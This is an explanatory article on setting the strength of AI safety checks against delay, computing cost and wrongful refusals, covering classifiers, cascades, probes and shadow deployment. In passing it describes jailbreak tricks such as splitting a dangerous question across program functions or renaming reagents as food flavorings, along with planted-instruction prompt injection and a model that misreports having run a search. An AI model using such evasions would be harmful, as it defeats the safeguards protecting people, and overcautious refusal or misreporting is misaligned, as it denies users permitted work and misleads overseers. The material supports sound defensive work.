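# Setting the strength of AI safety checks against delay and user friction

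## What does a stricter safety check cost?

While people use an AI system, safety checks screen requests, answers and actions for signs of harm. Some are classifiers, which are models that score text for danger. Others hold back an answer for review, or ask the user to approve an action before the system carries it out. Developers also train the main model to refuse harmful requests, but that training alone is too easy for determined users to get round. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this weakness as the reason for adding separate monitors to Google's language models.

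A stricter check stops more harm, but it may also make everyone wait longer, use more hardware, and obstruct legitimate users. Because harmful requests make up a very small share of ordinary traffic, these burdens fall almost entirely on legitimate users.

### Where checks can act

A network administrator might ask an AI agent (a language model that can also run commands and operate other software) to check whether a company server has a known security flaw and, if it does, to install the patch. The request is legitimate, but it looks much like one an intruder might type.

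The earliest check is on the input, where a classifier scores the prompt before the main model starts. Refusing at this point saves the computing that an answer would have used. But a prompt's wording may hide its purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, describes attackers who scattered a dangerous question across the functions of an innocent-looking program and told the model to reassemble it.

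Checks can also run during generation. A language model writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a classifier can score the answer as it grows and stop it partway. The classifier works better when it is also given the prompt. Attackers got past an earlier Anthropic classifier that checked only the answer by, for example, having the model refer to chemical reagents as food flavorings. OpenAI runs classifiers that can stop an answer partway on two of the three models in its GPT-5.6 family, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with them.

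A check on the finished output can't start until the whole answer has been written. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared thirteen configurations of safety checks and found that the same classifier added more delay when it ran after the answer than when it ran before. But waiting for the answer improved accuracy somewhat. The openly available classifier WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless prompts with alarming wording when it checked the prompt alone, and fewer than 5% when it checked the answer too.

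An agent can also be checked just before it acts. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry development platform lists tool calls (what the agent proposes to send to another program) and tool responses (what comes back) as places to check, along with user input and output. Tool responses need screening because a file or web page may contain planted instructions. Besides blocking content, the checks described in Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the manual for a programming library, can let it pass, redact part of it, have the model try again, or hold a tool call until someone approves it. The administrator's agent might therefore inspect the server without interruption, then stop to ask before it installs anything.

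### Strength, errors and costs

Intervention strength is how readily and how severely a check acts. It depends on the check's threshold (the score above which it fires), its scope (which stages, subjects and users it covers) and what happens when it fires. The operating point is the setting in use, together with the error rates and delay that result.

A setting's name is a poor guide to its strength. Microsoft's "Low" setting flags everything from low severity upward, so it catches more than "Medium" or "High", yet the documentation labels it the least restrictive. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) uses a "strict" filter that replaces an answer once the estimated probability of harm reaches 0.8 and a "mild" one that does so at 0.5, so the mild filter blocks more when both are given the same answers.

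A check can go wrong in two ways. Its false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests or actions that it wrongly flags. Its false negative rate is the share of harmful ones that it misses, and recall is one minus that rate. If *s* is the score a classifier gives and *τ* the threshold, then

FPR(*τ*) = P(*s* > *τ* | legitimate), and FNR(*τ*) = P(*s* ≤ *τ* | harmful).

When *τ* is lowered, the check still flags every request it flagged before, and usually flags more. Some of the additional requests are harmful, which lowers the false negative rate, but others are legitimate, which raises the false positive rate. At the extremes, the check avoids all false negatives by blocking every request, or all false positives by blocking none. A single threshold could avoid both errors only if every harmful request scored higher than every legitimate one.

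A single false positive rate for a whole service can hide a much higher rate for people whose legitimate work is closest to the forbidden subject, such as cybersecurity. Kramár and colleagues' test prompts included a harmless request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked and a harmful request for instructions on attacking a database. The classifier they selected wrongly flagged 6.7% of the short harmless security questions, but only 0.7% of coding requests unrelated to security. It missed 8.6% of the short attacks.

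The remaining drawbacks are latency and computing overhead, which affect everyone, whether or not the check fires. Latency is the time a user or program waits, and Wang and colleagues measure how much a check adds by subtracting the average response time without it from the average with it. Two narrower measures are time to first token, the wait before a response begins to appear, and tail latency, the delay in the slowest requests, usually given as the 95th or 99th percentile. Computing overhead is the extra processing and memory the check needs, which developers often express as a percentage of what a baseline system uses.

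User friction is the effort, interruption or loss of quality that a check imposes on legitimate use. It includes over-refusal, in which a system refuses something its own policy allows, and the time people spend rewording questions or clicking through approvals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's first generation of classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

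The strength of a safety check is easier to report than the friction it causes. OpenAI writes that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and that such measures "can create friction for benign users". The tenfold figure doesn't separate attacks from legitimate work, so on its own it doesn't show how much of the increase was protection.

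### Which settings are worth considering

Because a stricter check can have several drawbacks, one setting may be better than another in some respects and worse in others. The four settings below are invented for illustration.

| Invented setting | Harmful requests missed | Legitimate requests blocked | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0.1% | 50 ms |
| B | 10% | 0.1% | 200 ms |
| C | 12% | 0.3% | 250 ms |
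| D | 5% | 1% | 200 ms |

B misses less than C, blocks fewer legitimate requests and is faster, so nobody who cares only about these three measures has a reason to pick C. One setting *dominates* another if it matches or beats it on every measure and beats it on at least one, so B dominates C. None of A, B and D dominates another. A is the fastest of the three but misses the most, while D misses the least but blocks ten times as many legitimate requests as either A or B. These three settings form the Pareto frontier, the set of settings from which switching to improve one measure always makes another worse.

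One real system can also dominate another, though the result is rarely as clear. Anthropic compared its classifier systems partly by red-teaming, which means paying people or engaging experts to try to defeat a safeguard. Participants tried to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five. One system ran a single classifier over every exchange. Another, a cascade, screened all traffic with a classifier that needs little computing and sent only suspicious cases to one that needs more. The cascade used less than a fifth of the computing that the single classifier did. It refused 0.036% of live traffic, compared with 0.038% for the single classifier, and had 0.00878 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, compared with 0.00885.

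The cascade did better on both computing and measured vulnerability. The difference in computing is large enough for an operator to choose the cascade on that basis, but the vulnerability rates rest on five successful attacks against the cascade and two against the single classifier, so the two are best treated as equally robust. Kramár and colleagues attach a similar caution to their own comparison. As the expensive stage of a cascade, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost, but the error bars mostly overlapped.

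A finding that one classifier beats another on both harmless and harmful prompts also holds only for the test that produced it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran ten publicly available classifiers on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B let through 91.2% of the harmless prompts and caught 82.0% of the harmful ones, beating four of the other nine classifiers on both measures. The remaining five let through more harmless prompts but caught fewer harmful ones. The one that caught the fewest, a version of LlamaGuard, let through 99.4% of the harmless prompts and caught 4.5% of the harmful ones.

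On the 145 prompts that Young wrote for the study, however, Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy was 33.8%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, one of the four it had beaten, reached 49.7%. The mix of new prompts may explain part of the reversal. All but ten were harmful, which favours a classifier that flags freely, and the Granite model had wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts in the full test. Even so, an operator choosing between the two on the headline results would have rejected the one that performed better on unfamiliar attacks.

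### Choosing a setting, and changing what there is to choose from

People who agree on the measures and trust the numbers can discard dominated settings without making a judgement about values, but they need one to choose among the remaining settings. In the invented example, moving from B to D halves the missed harm and multiplies the wrongful blocks by ten. This may be worthwhile for a model that could help someone culture a pathogen, but it would be absurd for a recipe assistant. The frontier is the same in both cases, but they differ in how many harmful requests arrive, how much damage one of them can do and how much harm a wrongful refusal does. The table includes none of these quantities.

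Choosing a single best option requires a judgment about how much weight to give each objective. Kramár and colleagues count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack when they set their threshold. Abdulkadir puts 80% of the weight on two kinds of successful attack and 10% on delay. He acknowledges that he picked these weights by hand and suggests that a real deployment would probably keep the objectives separate.

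Giving each score equal weight is also a judgement. Wang and colleagues averaged five normalised scores, two for security and one each for delay, memory use and false positives. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, ranked first, although on average it let through about 60% of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The version of the GuardReasoner classifier that screens prompts ranked last because it was slow and needed a great deal of memory, even though it let the fewest attacks succeed of any defence in the study. A hospital and a hobbyist could both accept these measurements and reasonably rank the defences in opposite orders, because they may weight security, delay and memory use differently.

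Changing a threshold or picking a different setting from the list moves an operator along the frontier, while a better design can move the frontier itself. Suppose engineers found a setting E that missed 5% of harmful requests, blocked 0.1% of legitimate ones and added 50 ms. E would dominate A, B and D, so the operator would no longer have to choose between B and D. Arguments about whether a check is "too strict" often confuse these two changes, with one person asking for a lower setting on the present design and another for a design that causes less delay or blocks fewer legitimate requests at the present setting.

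Activation probes are one way to improve the trade-off between a check's strictness and the computation it needs. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the internal values the main model has already computed while processing the text, so it adds only its own arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that on an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, against roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Because probes add so little computation, they also work well as the first stage of a cascade.

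A fallback sends a flagged request to a less capable model rather than refusing it, so a wrongly flagged user gets a weaker answer instead of none. This doesn't change the check's error rates, but it reduces the harm from each false positive. OpenAI offers something similar with GPT-5.6, letting users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a prompt on a less capable model.

A newer safety system can be better than an older one in some ways and worse in others. Anthropic's latest system, which puts a probe in front of a larger classifier, needs about an eighth of the computing of the earlier cascade. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of any system in the comparison. However, the new system refuses 0.050% of live traffic, compared with 0.036% for the earlier one. The systems protected different models, so these figures are only roughly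 comparable. Anthropic's researchers judge the newer system the best trade-off, but an operator with spare hardware and users who are quick to leave after a refusal could reasonably prefer the older one.

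## How much delay and computing do checks add?

A check that takes 0.2 seconds can delay the first word of an answer by 0.2 seconds, by eight seconds or not at all, depending on when it runs. It may use about the same amount of computing in each case. Knowing how much extra computing Anthropic's first classifiers needed, for example, isn't enough to work out how much longer users waited.

### Measuring the delay

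A comparison of response times with and without a check is fair only if both runs use the same requests. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications*, a guide to the chip maker's own safety software, describes such a comparison using 215 interactions with a company chatbot. NVIDIA first ran the chatbot with no checks, then added a content filter on prompts and answers, followed by a jailbreak detector and a filter that keeps the conversation on topic.

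| Checks in place | Mean time | 95th percentile | Policy violations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s | 0.97 s | 75.0% |
| Content filter | 1.29 s | 1.38 s | 83.0% |
| Content filter and jailbreak detector | 1.36 s | 1.45 s | 89.1% |
| All three | 1.44 s | 1.66 s | 98.9% |

NVIDIA concludes that the first layer causes most of the delay and that later ones add little, which is true of the mean but less so of the slowest requests. The topic filter added only 0.08 seconds to the mean but 0.21 seconds to the 95th percentile, about half of what the content filter had added to it. In a test of 215 interactions, that percentile depends on the eleven or so slowest, so a repeat might give a different figure. An operator who worries about slow requests needs a much larger sample.

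The average delay also depends on which requests are tested. NVIDIA's test interactions included some that the chatbot was supposed to refuse. When a check blocks a prompt at the input, the request finishes early, which lowers the average. Averaging only over requests that pass gives a better estimate of the delay legitimate users experience.

NVIDIA timed whole responses. That is the right measure for a program that needs the full answer before it can start work, but a person reading a chat reply as it appears will notice the time to first token more.

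Long inputs can make a check much slower. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) reports timings on six sets of prompts for PIGuard, a small classifier that detects attempts to hijack a model. PIGuard took about 0.03 seconds per prompt on five of the sets and 1.1 seconds on the sixth, which contained long prompts. The overall average of 0.21 seconds is therefore far from the typical time on any of the six sets.

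Heavy traffic has a similar effect, because requests queue. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with random arrivals, randomly varying service times and one server, the average time from arrival to verdict is

*S* / (1 − *u*),

where *S* is the average time a check takes on an idle server and *u* is the share of the time the server is busy. A check that takes 150 milliseconds on an idle server takes 300 when the server is busy half the time, and 1.5 seconds when it is busy 90% of the time. Real systems are more complicated, but a test on a quiet machine will still understate the delay at the busiest hour.

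### Before the model or beside it

Suppose the main model needs *F* seconds to produce its first token and an input check needs *C* seconds. If the model waits for the check's verdict before it starts, the first token appears after *C* + *F*, so the user waits the whole of *C* longer. If both start together and the system holds the first token until the verdict arrives, the token appears after whichever is longer. The added delay is then

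max(0, *C* − *F*).

Suppose a model takes 0.4 seconds to start responding. If a check must finish before the model starts, a 0.2-second check adds 0.2 seconds of delay and a one-second check adds one second. If the check runs alongside the model and the response waits for the check, the 0.2-second check adds no delay and the one-second check adds 0.6 seconds.

A check that runs at the same time as the main model still needs its own computing, and the model wastes a little more by starting work on requests that the check then blocks. If the two share processors, each may also slow the other down and so raise *F*. An operator should therefore time the whole system rather than add up times measured for each part alone.

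When the main model works as an agent, it can safely draft a command while the check is running, but the system must not carry out the command until the check is finished.

### Checking an answer as it appears

The delay from an output check depends on how much text the system holds back. In an invented example, a model starts answering after 0.4 seconds and writes 400 tokens at 50 tokens a second, and each run of the check takes 0.2 seconds. The times below are calculated from these figures.

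| How the system handles the text | First text appears | Answer complete | Shown before the first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.4 s | 8.4 s | – |
| Hold the whole answer | 8.6 s | 8.6 s | Nothing |
| Hold 50 tokens at a time | 1.6 s | 8.6 s | Nothing |
| Show text at once and check behind it | 0.4 s | 8.4 s | About 60 tokens |

Holding the whole answer for the check adds 0.2 seconds to the total time but 8.2 seconds to the time to first token. Reporting only the total would make the check seem to add almost no delay, although the user waits more than eight extra seconds before seeing any text.

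Releasing the text in approved blocks, usually called synchronous filtering, removes most of that wait. Smaller blocks reach the user sooner but need more checks, and they give the classifier less context unless it rereads the earlier blocks. Over eight blocks of 50 tokens, rereading everything each time means processing 1,800 tokens instead of 400, unless the classifier can reuse its earlier calculations. Even with rereading, a harmful answer may look innocent for several blocks, and the user already has the first part by the time the classifier recognises it.

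Asynchronous filtering shows text immediately and checks it in the background. This adds no wait, but in the example the user has seen about 60 tokens before the first verdict arrives. The application can then stop the answer, as OpenAI's classifiers can with GPT-5.6, and remove the text from the screen. Removal does little good if the user has already copied the text or another program has acted on it. Asynchronous filtering is therefore much better suited to catching rude language in a shopping assistant than instructions for making a weapon, where a few lines could matter. It gives no protection against a harmful command that an agent runs as soon as it appears.

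### When delays add up

The network administrator's agent might take 40 actions to inspect a server and install a patch. If a check delays each action by 150 milliseconds, the task takes 6 seconds longer. This would be hard to notice in a ten-minute task, but it would lengthen a 30-second task by a fifth.

Some checks also make the agent try again. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard for agents that operate a computer. Before each step, the agent proposes one or more actions, and a language model predicts the effects of each, both immediately and later in the task. In the paper's example, an agent setting up a project proposes changing the computer's main Python version, which would solve the immediate problem but break other software that depends on the old version. If none of the proposed actions passes, the agent receives an explanation and proposes new ones,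 up to a fixed number of attempts.

With three proposals per attempt, two attempts and 150 milliseconds per prediction, the checks on a single step would take 0.9 seconds if they ran one after another. Running the three predictions in each attempt at the same time would cut this to 0.3 seconds, but the second attempt can't begin until the first has failed. The agent also needs time to generate new actions. But a retry can save time if it prevents a mistake that would ruin the task. Chen and colleagues report that on one benchmark their safeguard improved task performance by up to 21.4% over checks that look only at the present action. For agents, the time to finish the task successfully is a better measure than the delay per check.

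Rare slow responses accumulate as well. Suppose a request must pass five checks in a row, each of which is slow 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is slow is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

If each of five checks is slow 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 5% of requests will have at least one slow check. Running the checks side by side shortens the usual wait but doesn't change this figure, because the request still has to wait for the slowest check. The figure can fall towards 1% if the checks tend to be slow at the same moments, perhaps because they share an overloaded server. If an agent takes 40 actions per task with one such check on each, and the delays are independent, about a third of its tasks will have at least one slow check, even though such delays are rare for single requests.

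### Specialised filters and general-purpose models

How long a check takes depends largely on the kind of model that performs it. Waibl and colleagues tested 33 systems from 17 developers that an operator can put around a language model. Some are specialised filters trained to recognise harmful text or attacks. The others are general-purpose models, given a short instruction to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it wasn't.

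The test of ordinary moderation used 1,100 openly harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. The jailbreak test used about 19,000 prompts, including 1,945 harmless requests. Many of these harmless requests used the same disguises that attackers use, such as role-play or coded text.

| Test and system | Kind | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Mean time | Price per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
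| Moderation: Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
| Moderation: gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.06 |
| Moderation: GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s | $0.49 |
| Moderation: ShieldGemma-2B | Specialised | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 s | $0.02 |
| Jailbreaks: Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| Jailbreaks: PIGuard | Specialised | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 s | $0.07 |
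| Jailbreaks: GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s | $1.05 |
| Jailbreaks: GPT-5-mini | General | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 s | $0.11 |

On ordinary moderation, the best specialised filters were as accurate as the best general models, and the typical specialised filter was about five times faster. Part of that gap exists because the researchers ran many of the specialised filters on rented hardware, without counting network time, but reached all the general models over the internet. Among systems reached over the internet, the specialised ones were still about three times faster. But the fastest filter in the moderation test, ShieldGemma-2B, missed more than four-fifths of the harmful prompts.

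The results for Qwen3Guard also show that a stricter check need not be slower. This classifier can label a prompt safe, unsafe or controversial. It caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts when the researchers counted "controversial" as harmful and 82.3% when they didn't, with the same computation either way. It flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but with so few, the true false positive rate could be as high as 1.3%. The researchers also chose prompts that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, whereas Young found that the same family of classifiers did poorly on newly written attacks.

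General models did better than specialised detectors on jailbreaks. The specialised detectors flagged a median of 50.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 14.2% for the general models. Waibl and colleagues think the detectors react more to a prompt's jailbreak wording than to the request it contains. Whether this is a fault depends on what the operator wants. The benchmark counts a harmless question in a jailbreak's wording as harmless, but a bank whose customers have no reason to write in code might be happy to block it. Blocking such questions in a general chatbot, where users enjoy role-play, would annoy many of them.

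The general models judged better, but across the jailbreak and prompt-injection tests the typical one took 37 times as long as the typical specialised detector. GPT-5.2 also cost about 16 times as much per prompt as PIGuard, one of the specialised detectors, but GPT-5-mini cost less than twice as much. GPT-5-mini caught more attacks than PIGuard, with far fewer false alarms, so an operator who can accept a delay of about a second doesn't necessarily need the most expensive model.

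The ranking changed again for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the model to follow. PIGuard caught 92.1% of these attacks and wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. But the general models were asked whether a prompt was harmful, and an injected instruction may not be obviously harmful. Asking them about injection instead might have narrowed the gap.

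Using a single short instruction may understate some models' accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was ten percentage points more accurate on ordinary moderation with a longer instruction. The researchers also turned the models' reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, which kept them fast but may have made them somewhat less accurate.

In the benchmark's predecessor, simply asking a leading general model whether a question was harmful worked better than using specialised products, according to *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*. Specialised filters now match the general models on ordinary moderation. Waibl and colleagues' abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, covered 28 systems from 17 providers. It reported that specialised filters were 5 to 10 times as fast in moderation and cost about a tenth as much. For jailbreaks, it reported that the leading general models cost 10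 to 50 times as much and took 5 to 10 times as long. The full paper reports the same broad pattern but no longer claims that specialised filters are cheaper as a class.

A filter's cost depends heavily on how the operator runs it. A graphics processor that handles one prompt at a time leaves much of its capacity idle. Qwen3Guard's cost fell from 13 cents per thousand prompts to less than half a cent when it processed up to 512 prompts together on a slower, cheaper processor. That took it from twice the cost of gpt-oss-120b to about a fifteenth of it.

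Batching saves computing but does not reduce delay. The average time per prompt fell from 190 milliseconds to about 10 only because the processor was working on many prompts at once. At that rate, a full batch of 512 takes around five seconds, and a prompt may have to wait for the whole batch to finish. Large batches therefore work well for reviewing past conversations, but not for checks that a user is waiting for. A busy service can shorten the wait by using smaller batches, which take more computing per prompt.

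### Why written reasoning is slow

Many specialised filters answer in a word or two. Others write out their reasoning first, which tends to help with ambiguous requests, but each token of reasoning needs another pass through the model. GuardReasoner, which came last in Wang and colleagues' ranking, is a filter that writes out its reasoning.

Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, compared it with Llama Guard 3, which gives only a verdict, and with their own CoLaGuard, which reasons without writing. All three have about 8 billion parameters and ran on the same type of processor. The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

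F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The scores below are averages over ten tests of prompts and answers.

| Guard model | Tokens written per check | Time per check | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 289.4 | 4,408 ms | 83.77 |
| CoLaGuard | 12.9 | 342 ms | 83.78 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.7 | 111 ms | 75.55 |

GuardReasoner takes about 15 milliseconds to write each token, so its delay depends almost entirely on how many tokens it writes. A smaller version with 3 billion parameters was only 14% faster because it wrote almost as many tokens.

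CoLaGuard is 12.9 times as fast as GuardReasoner, with practically the same F1 score. Instead of writing out its reasoning, it takes six hidden steps and then gives its verdict. In each hidden step, the model blends the internal values it has just computed with a weighted average of the words it would probably have written next, and uses the result as its next input without choosing a word. To train it, the researchers start with a model that writes out its reasoning and, over several rounds, replace one written step at a time with hidden steps.

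The hidden steps seem to help somewhat. When Sai and colleagues ran the trained model without them, its F1 score fell from 83.78 to 80.92. That is still well above Llama Guard 3's score, so much of CoLaGuard's lead over the simpler classifier probably comes from its training. F1 scores don't show how many legitimate requests each model would block in ordinary use, where harmful requests are much rarer than in these tests.

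Another drawback of CoLaGuard is that nobody can read its hidden steps. GuardReasoner's written explanation may not faithfully describe how it reached its decision, but a reviewer can examine it when a user complains. CoLaGuard's researchers warn that biases in the training data may be harder to detect in their system.

How much the speed matters depends on the timing described earlier. If the check runs alongside a main model that takes 0.4 seconds to produce its first token, both CoLaGuard and Llama Guard 3 would finish before that token was ready, so the user would get CoLaGuard's better judgement without waiting longer. GuardReasoner would delay the first token by 4 seconds. If an agent had to wait for a verdict on each of 40 actions, the checks would add about 4 seconds in total with Llama Guard 3, 14 seconds with CoLaGuard and nearly 3 minutes with GuardReasoner.

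### How long people are willing to wait

NVIDIA considers an extra half second acceptable in return for catching more violations. That may be right for a company chatbot, but neither NVIDIA's test nor the timings of BELLS-O and CoLaGuard involved users. Delay matters to users only if it makes them give up, lose their train of thought or switch the check off, and none of these tests could measure that.

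An operator can measure how delay affects users by adding an artificial delay for a randomly chosen group while leaving the checks unchanged. Any difference in how many people abandon a request, or return the following week, is then due to the delay and not to wrongful refusals. The delay before the first token and the delay before the finished answer need separate trials, since they may not bother people equally. The results will apply only to the kind of use tested. Someone who has left a coding agent to work over lunch may not notice six extra seconds, while in a spoken conversation even half a second of silence can feel like a fault.

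## How is the burden on legitimate users measured?

An operator can measure delay directly, but counting wrongful refusals requires someone to decide which of the refused requests were legitimate. The operator can avoid making that decision by testing with prompts that researchers have already labelled harmless, although these may not resemble what users type, as unlabelled requests from live traffic do.

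### Test sets built to be difficult

Researchers who study over-refusal collect harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a request for the quickest way to kill a frozen process on a server. Young names two sets of such prompts, XSTest and OR-Bench. Every refusal of a harmless prompt is an error, so a developer can quickly see which kinds of wording wrongly set off a check.

Researchers chose these prompts for their difficulty, so a system's refusal rate on them differs from its refusal rate in ordinary use. OpenAI's figures show how large such a gap can be, although they concern unsafe answers, not refusals. On OpenAI's hard test, which uses real conversations in which earlier models had gone wrong, GPT-5.4's answers broke the harassment policy in 21.0% of conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) used ordinary conversations and estimated a rate of about 0.047%. After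 the release, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured 0.063% in live traffic.

Dividing every hard-test result by the same number wouldn't correct for this, because the gap differs greatly between subjects.

| Unsafe answers from GPT-5.4 | Hard prompts | Live traffic | Hard rate ÷ live rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | 331 |
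| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | 146 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% | 0 |

Tests built from hard prompts can also be wrong about whether a problem is getting better or worse. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the live rate of some kind of unsafe answer rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The hard test correctly predicted the direction in only seven. The harmless prompts in an over-refusal set are also chosen for their difficulty, so a system that refuses 15% of them may refuse far fewer requests in ordinary use, and a better score doesn't necessarily mean that users will meet fewer refusals.

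### Ten guard models on mostly everyday prompts

Young's comparison of ten guard models comes closer to ordinary use because most of its harmless prompts are everyday questions from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. The harmful prompts include 500 jailbreaks that people used in 2022 and 2023, prompts from two public test sets, and 135 that Young wrote. The error rates below are calculated from the accuracy Young reports for each model.

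| Guard model | Developer | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Alibaba | 8.8% | 18.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | Allen AI | 8.2% | 22.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | IBM | 12.0% | 22.9% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | Meta | 35.9% | 42.4% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | IBM | 34.3% | 50.1% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | Google | 5.7% | 55.1% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | NVIDIA | 10.2% | 55.2% |
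| ShieldGemma-9B | Google | 4.1% | 67.8% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | Meta | 2.7% | 78.2% |
| LlamaGuard-7B | Community version | 0.6% | 95.5% |

No model did well on both measures. Those that flagged fewer than 6% of the harmless prompts missed more than half of the harmful ones. Qwen3Guard flagged 8.8% of the harmless prompts here but none in Waibl and colleagues' moderation test, so its rate depends on the test.

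The paper also contains two inconsistencies. Its listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts, 610 of them harmless, but the stated totals are 1,445 and 510. A later passage gives Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's error rates as 25.7% on harmless prompts and 12.5% on harmful ones, far below the rates in the table. Some of this difference may come from outputs that contained no verdict, which the main results count as errors. In about 11% of cases, this model answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of judging it. An operator has to decide whether a missing verdict blocks the request, which raises the error rate on harmless prompts, or lets it through, which raises the error rate on harmful ones.

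### Samples of ordinary conversations

To set a threshold, an operator can run the check on a sample of ordinary requests, called a calibration set, and count how many it flags at each setting. If the sample contains hardly any harmful requests, nearly every flag is a mistake. Large developers can draw the sample from their own traffic. Others can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, shared by people who agreed to this in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

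People who know that strangers will read their conversations may leave out medical or legal troubles, which are among the subjects where a wrongful refusal matters most. WildChat is also old, and its conversations are short. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) sampled about 100,000 of them and found that two-thirds had no more than two user messages and that the user only said hello in 3%. A check that flags 0.05% of such a sample could flag a much larger share of paying customers' long technical conversations.

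Sheahan and Carroll tested how well WildChat represents live traffic by having recent OpenAI models write new replies to its old conversations. The rates of bad behaviour in these replies were typically within a factor of about three of the live rates. For six agent-related behaviours, such as misreporting what a tool had returned, the errors in the estimated rates were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat is therefore a reasonable starting point for a chatbot filter, but not for checks on an agent's actions.

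Test sets and old chats may also lack material that an application adds to a request. Many applications search a collection of documents and attach the results to the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guard models on 6,795 harmful questions, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages attached. The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on the questions and 8.4% of verdicts on the answers. One passage alone caused most of the effect, and verdicts on harmless questions changed too. An operator whose application attaches documents should measure false positives with those documents attached.

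### Shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, the operator runs a new check on live requests and records what it would have done, but doesn't let it block anything. Reviewers can then read a sample of the flagged requests and judge which were legitimate. Anthropic tested its latest classifier system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that the first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system's refusal rate in this trial was 0.05%.

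A silent trial tests the new check on current requests with their real context, and no user suffers from a badly chosen threshold. However, it requires extra computing, and the new check protects nobody during the trial. The operator also can't see how users would react to being flagged, because they still get a normal answer. Under a live check, a flagged user might try three more wordings, each of which could set off another flag.

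### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A shadow deployment needs a model already in service. For models it hasn't yet released, OpenAI uses deployment simulation. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for various kinds of bad behaviour. After the release, the researchers grade live traffic the same way to check how accurate the forecast was. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

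They express the error as a ratio,

max(forecast ÷ actual, actual ÷ forecast),

so a perfect forecast scores 1. Across the forecasts, the median error was 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If a forecast of 0.05% were off by that factor, the true rate would be either 0.033% or 0.075%.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gives a lower median error of 1.2, but for an easier problem. OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with the same model and compared the results with what it had done in deployment. The figure therefore includes error from the replay, such as tools behaving differently, but not error from changing the model or from changes in what users ask, so it is not the error to expect when forecasting a new model.

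Some forecasts were much worse than the median. For example, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, and it came closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours. It was more useful where a behaviour's rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in eight of eleven cases.

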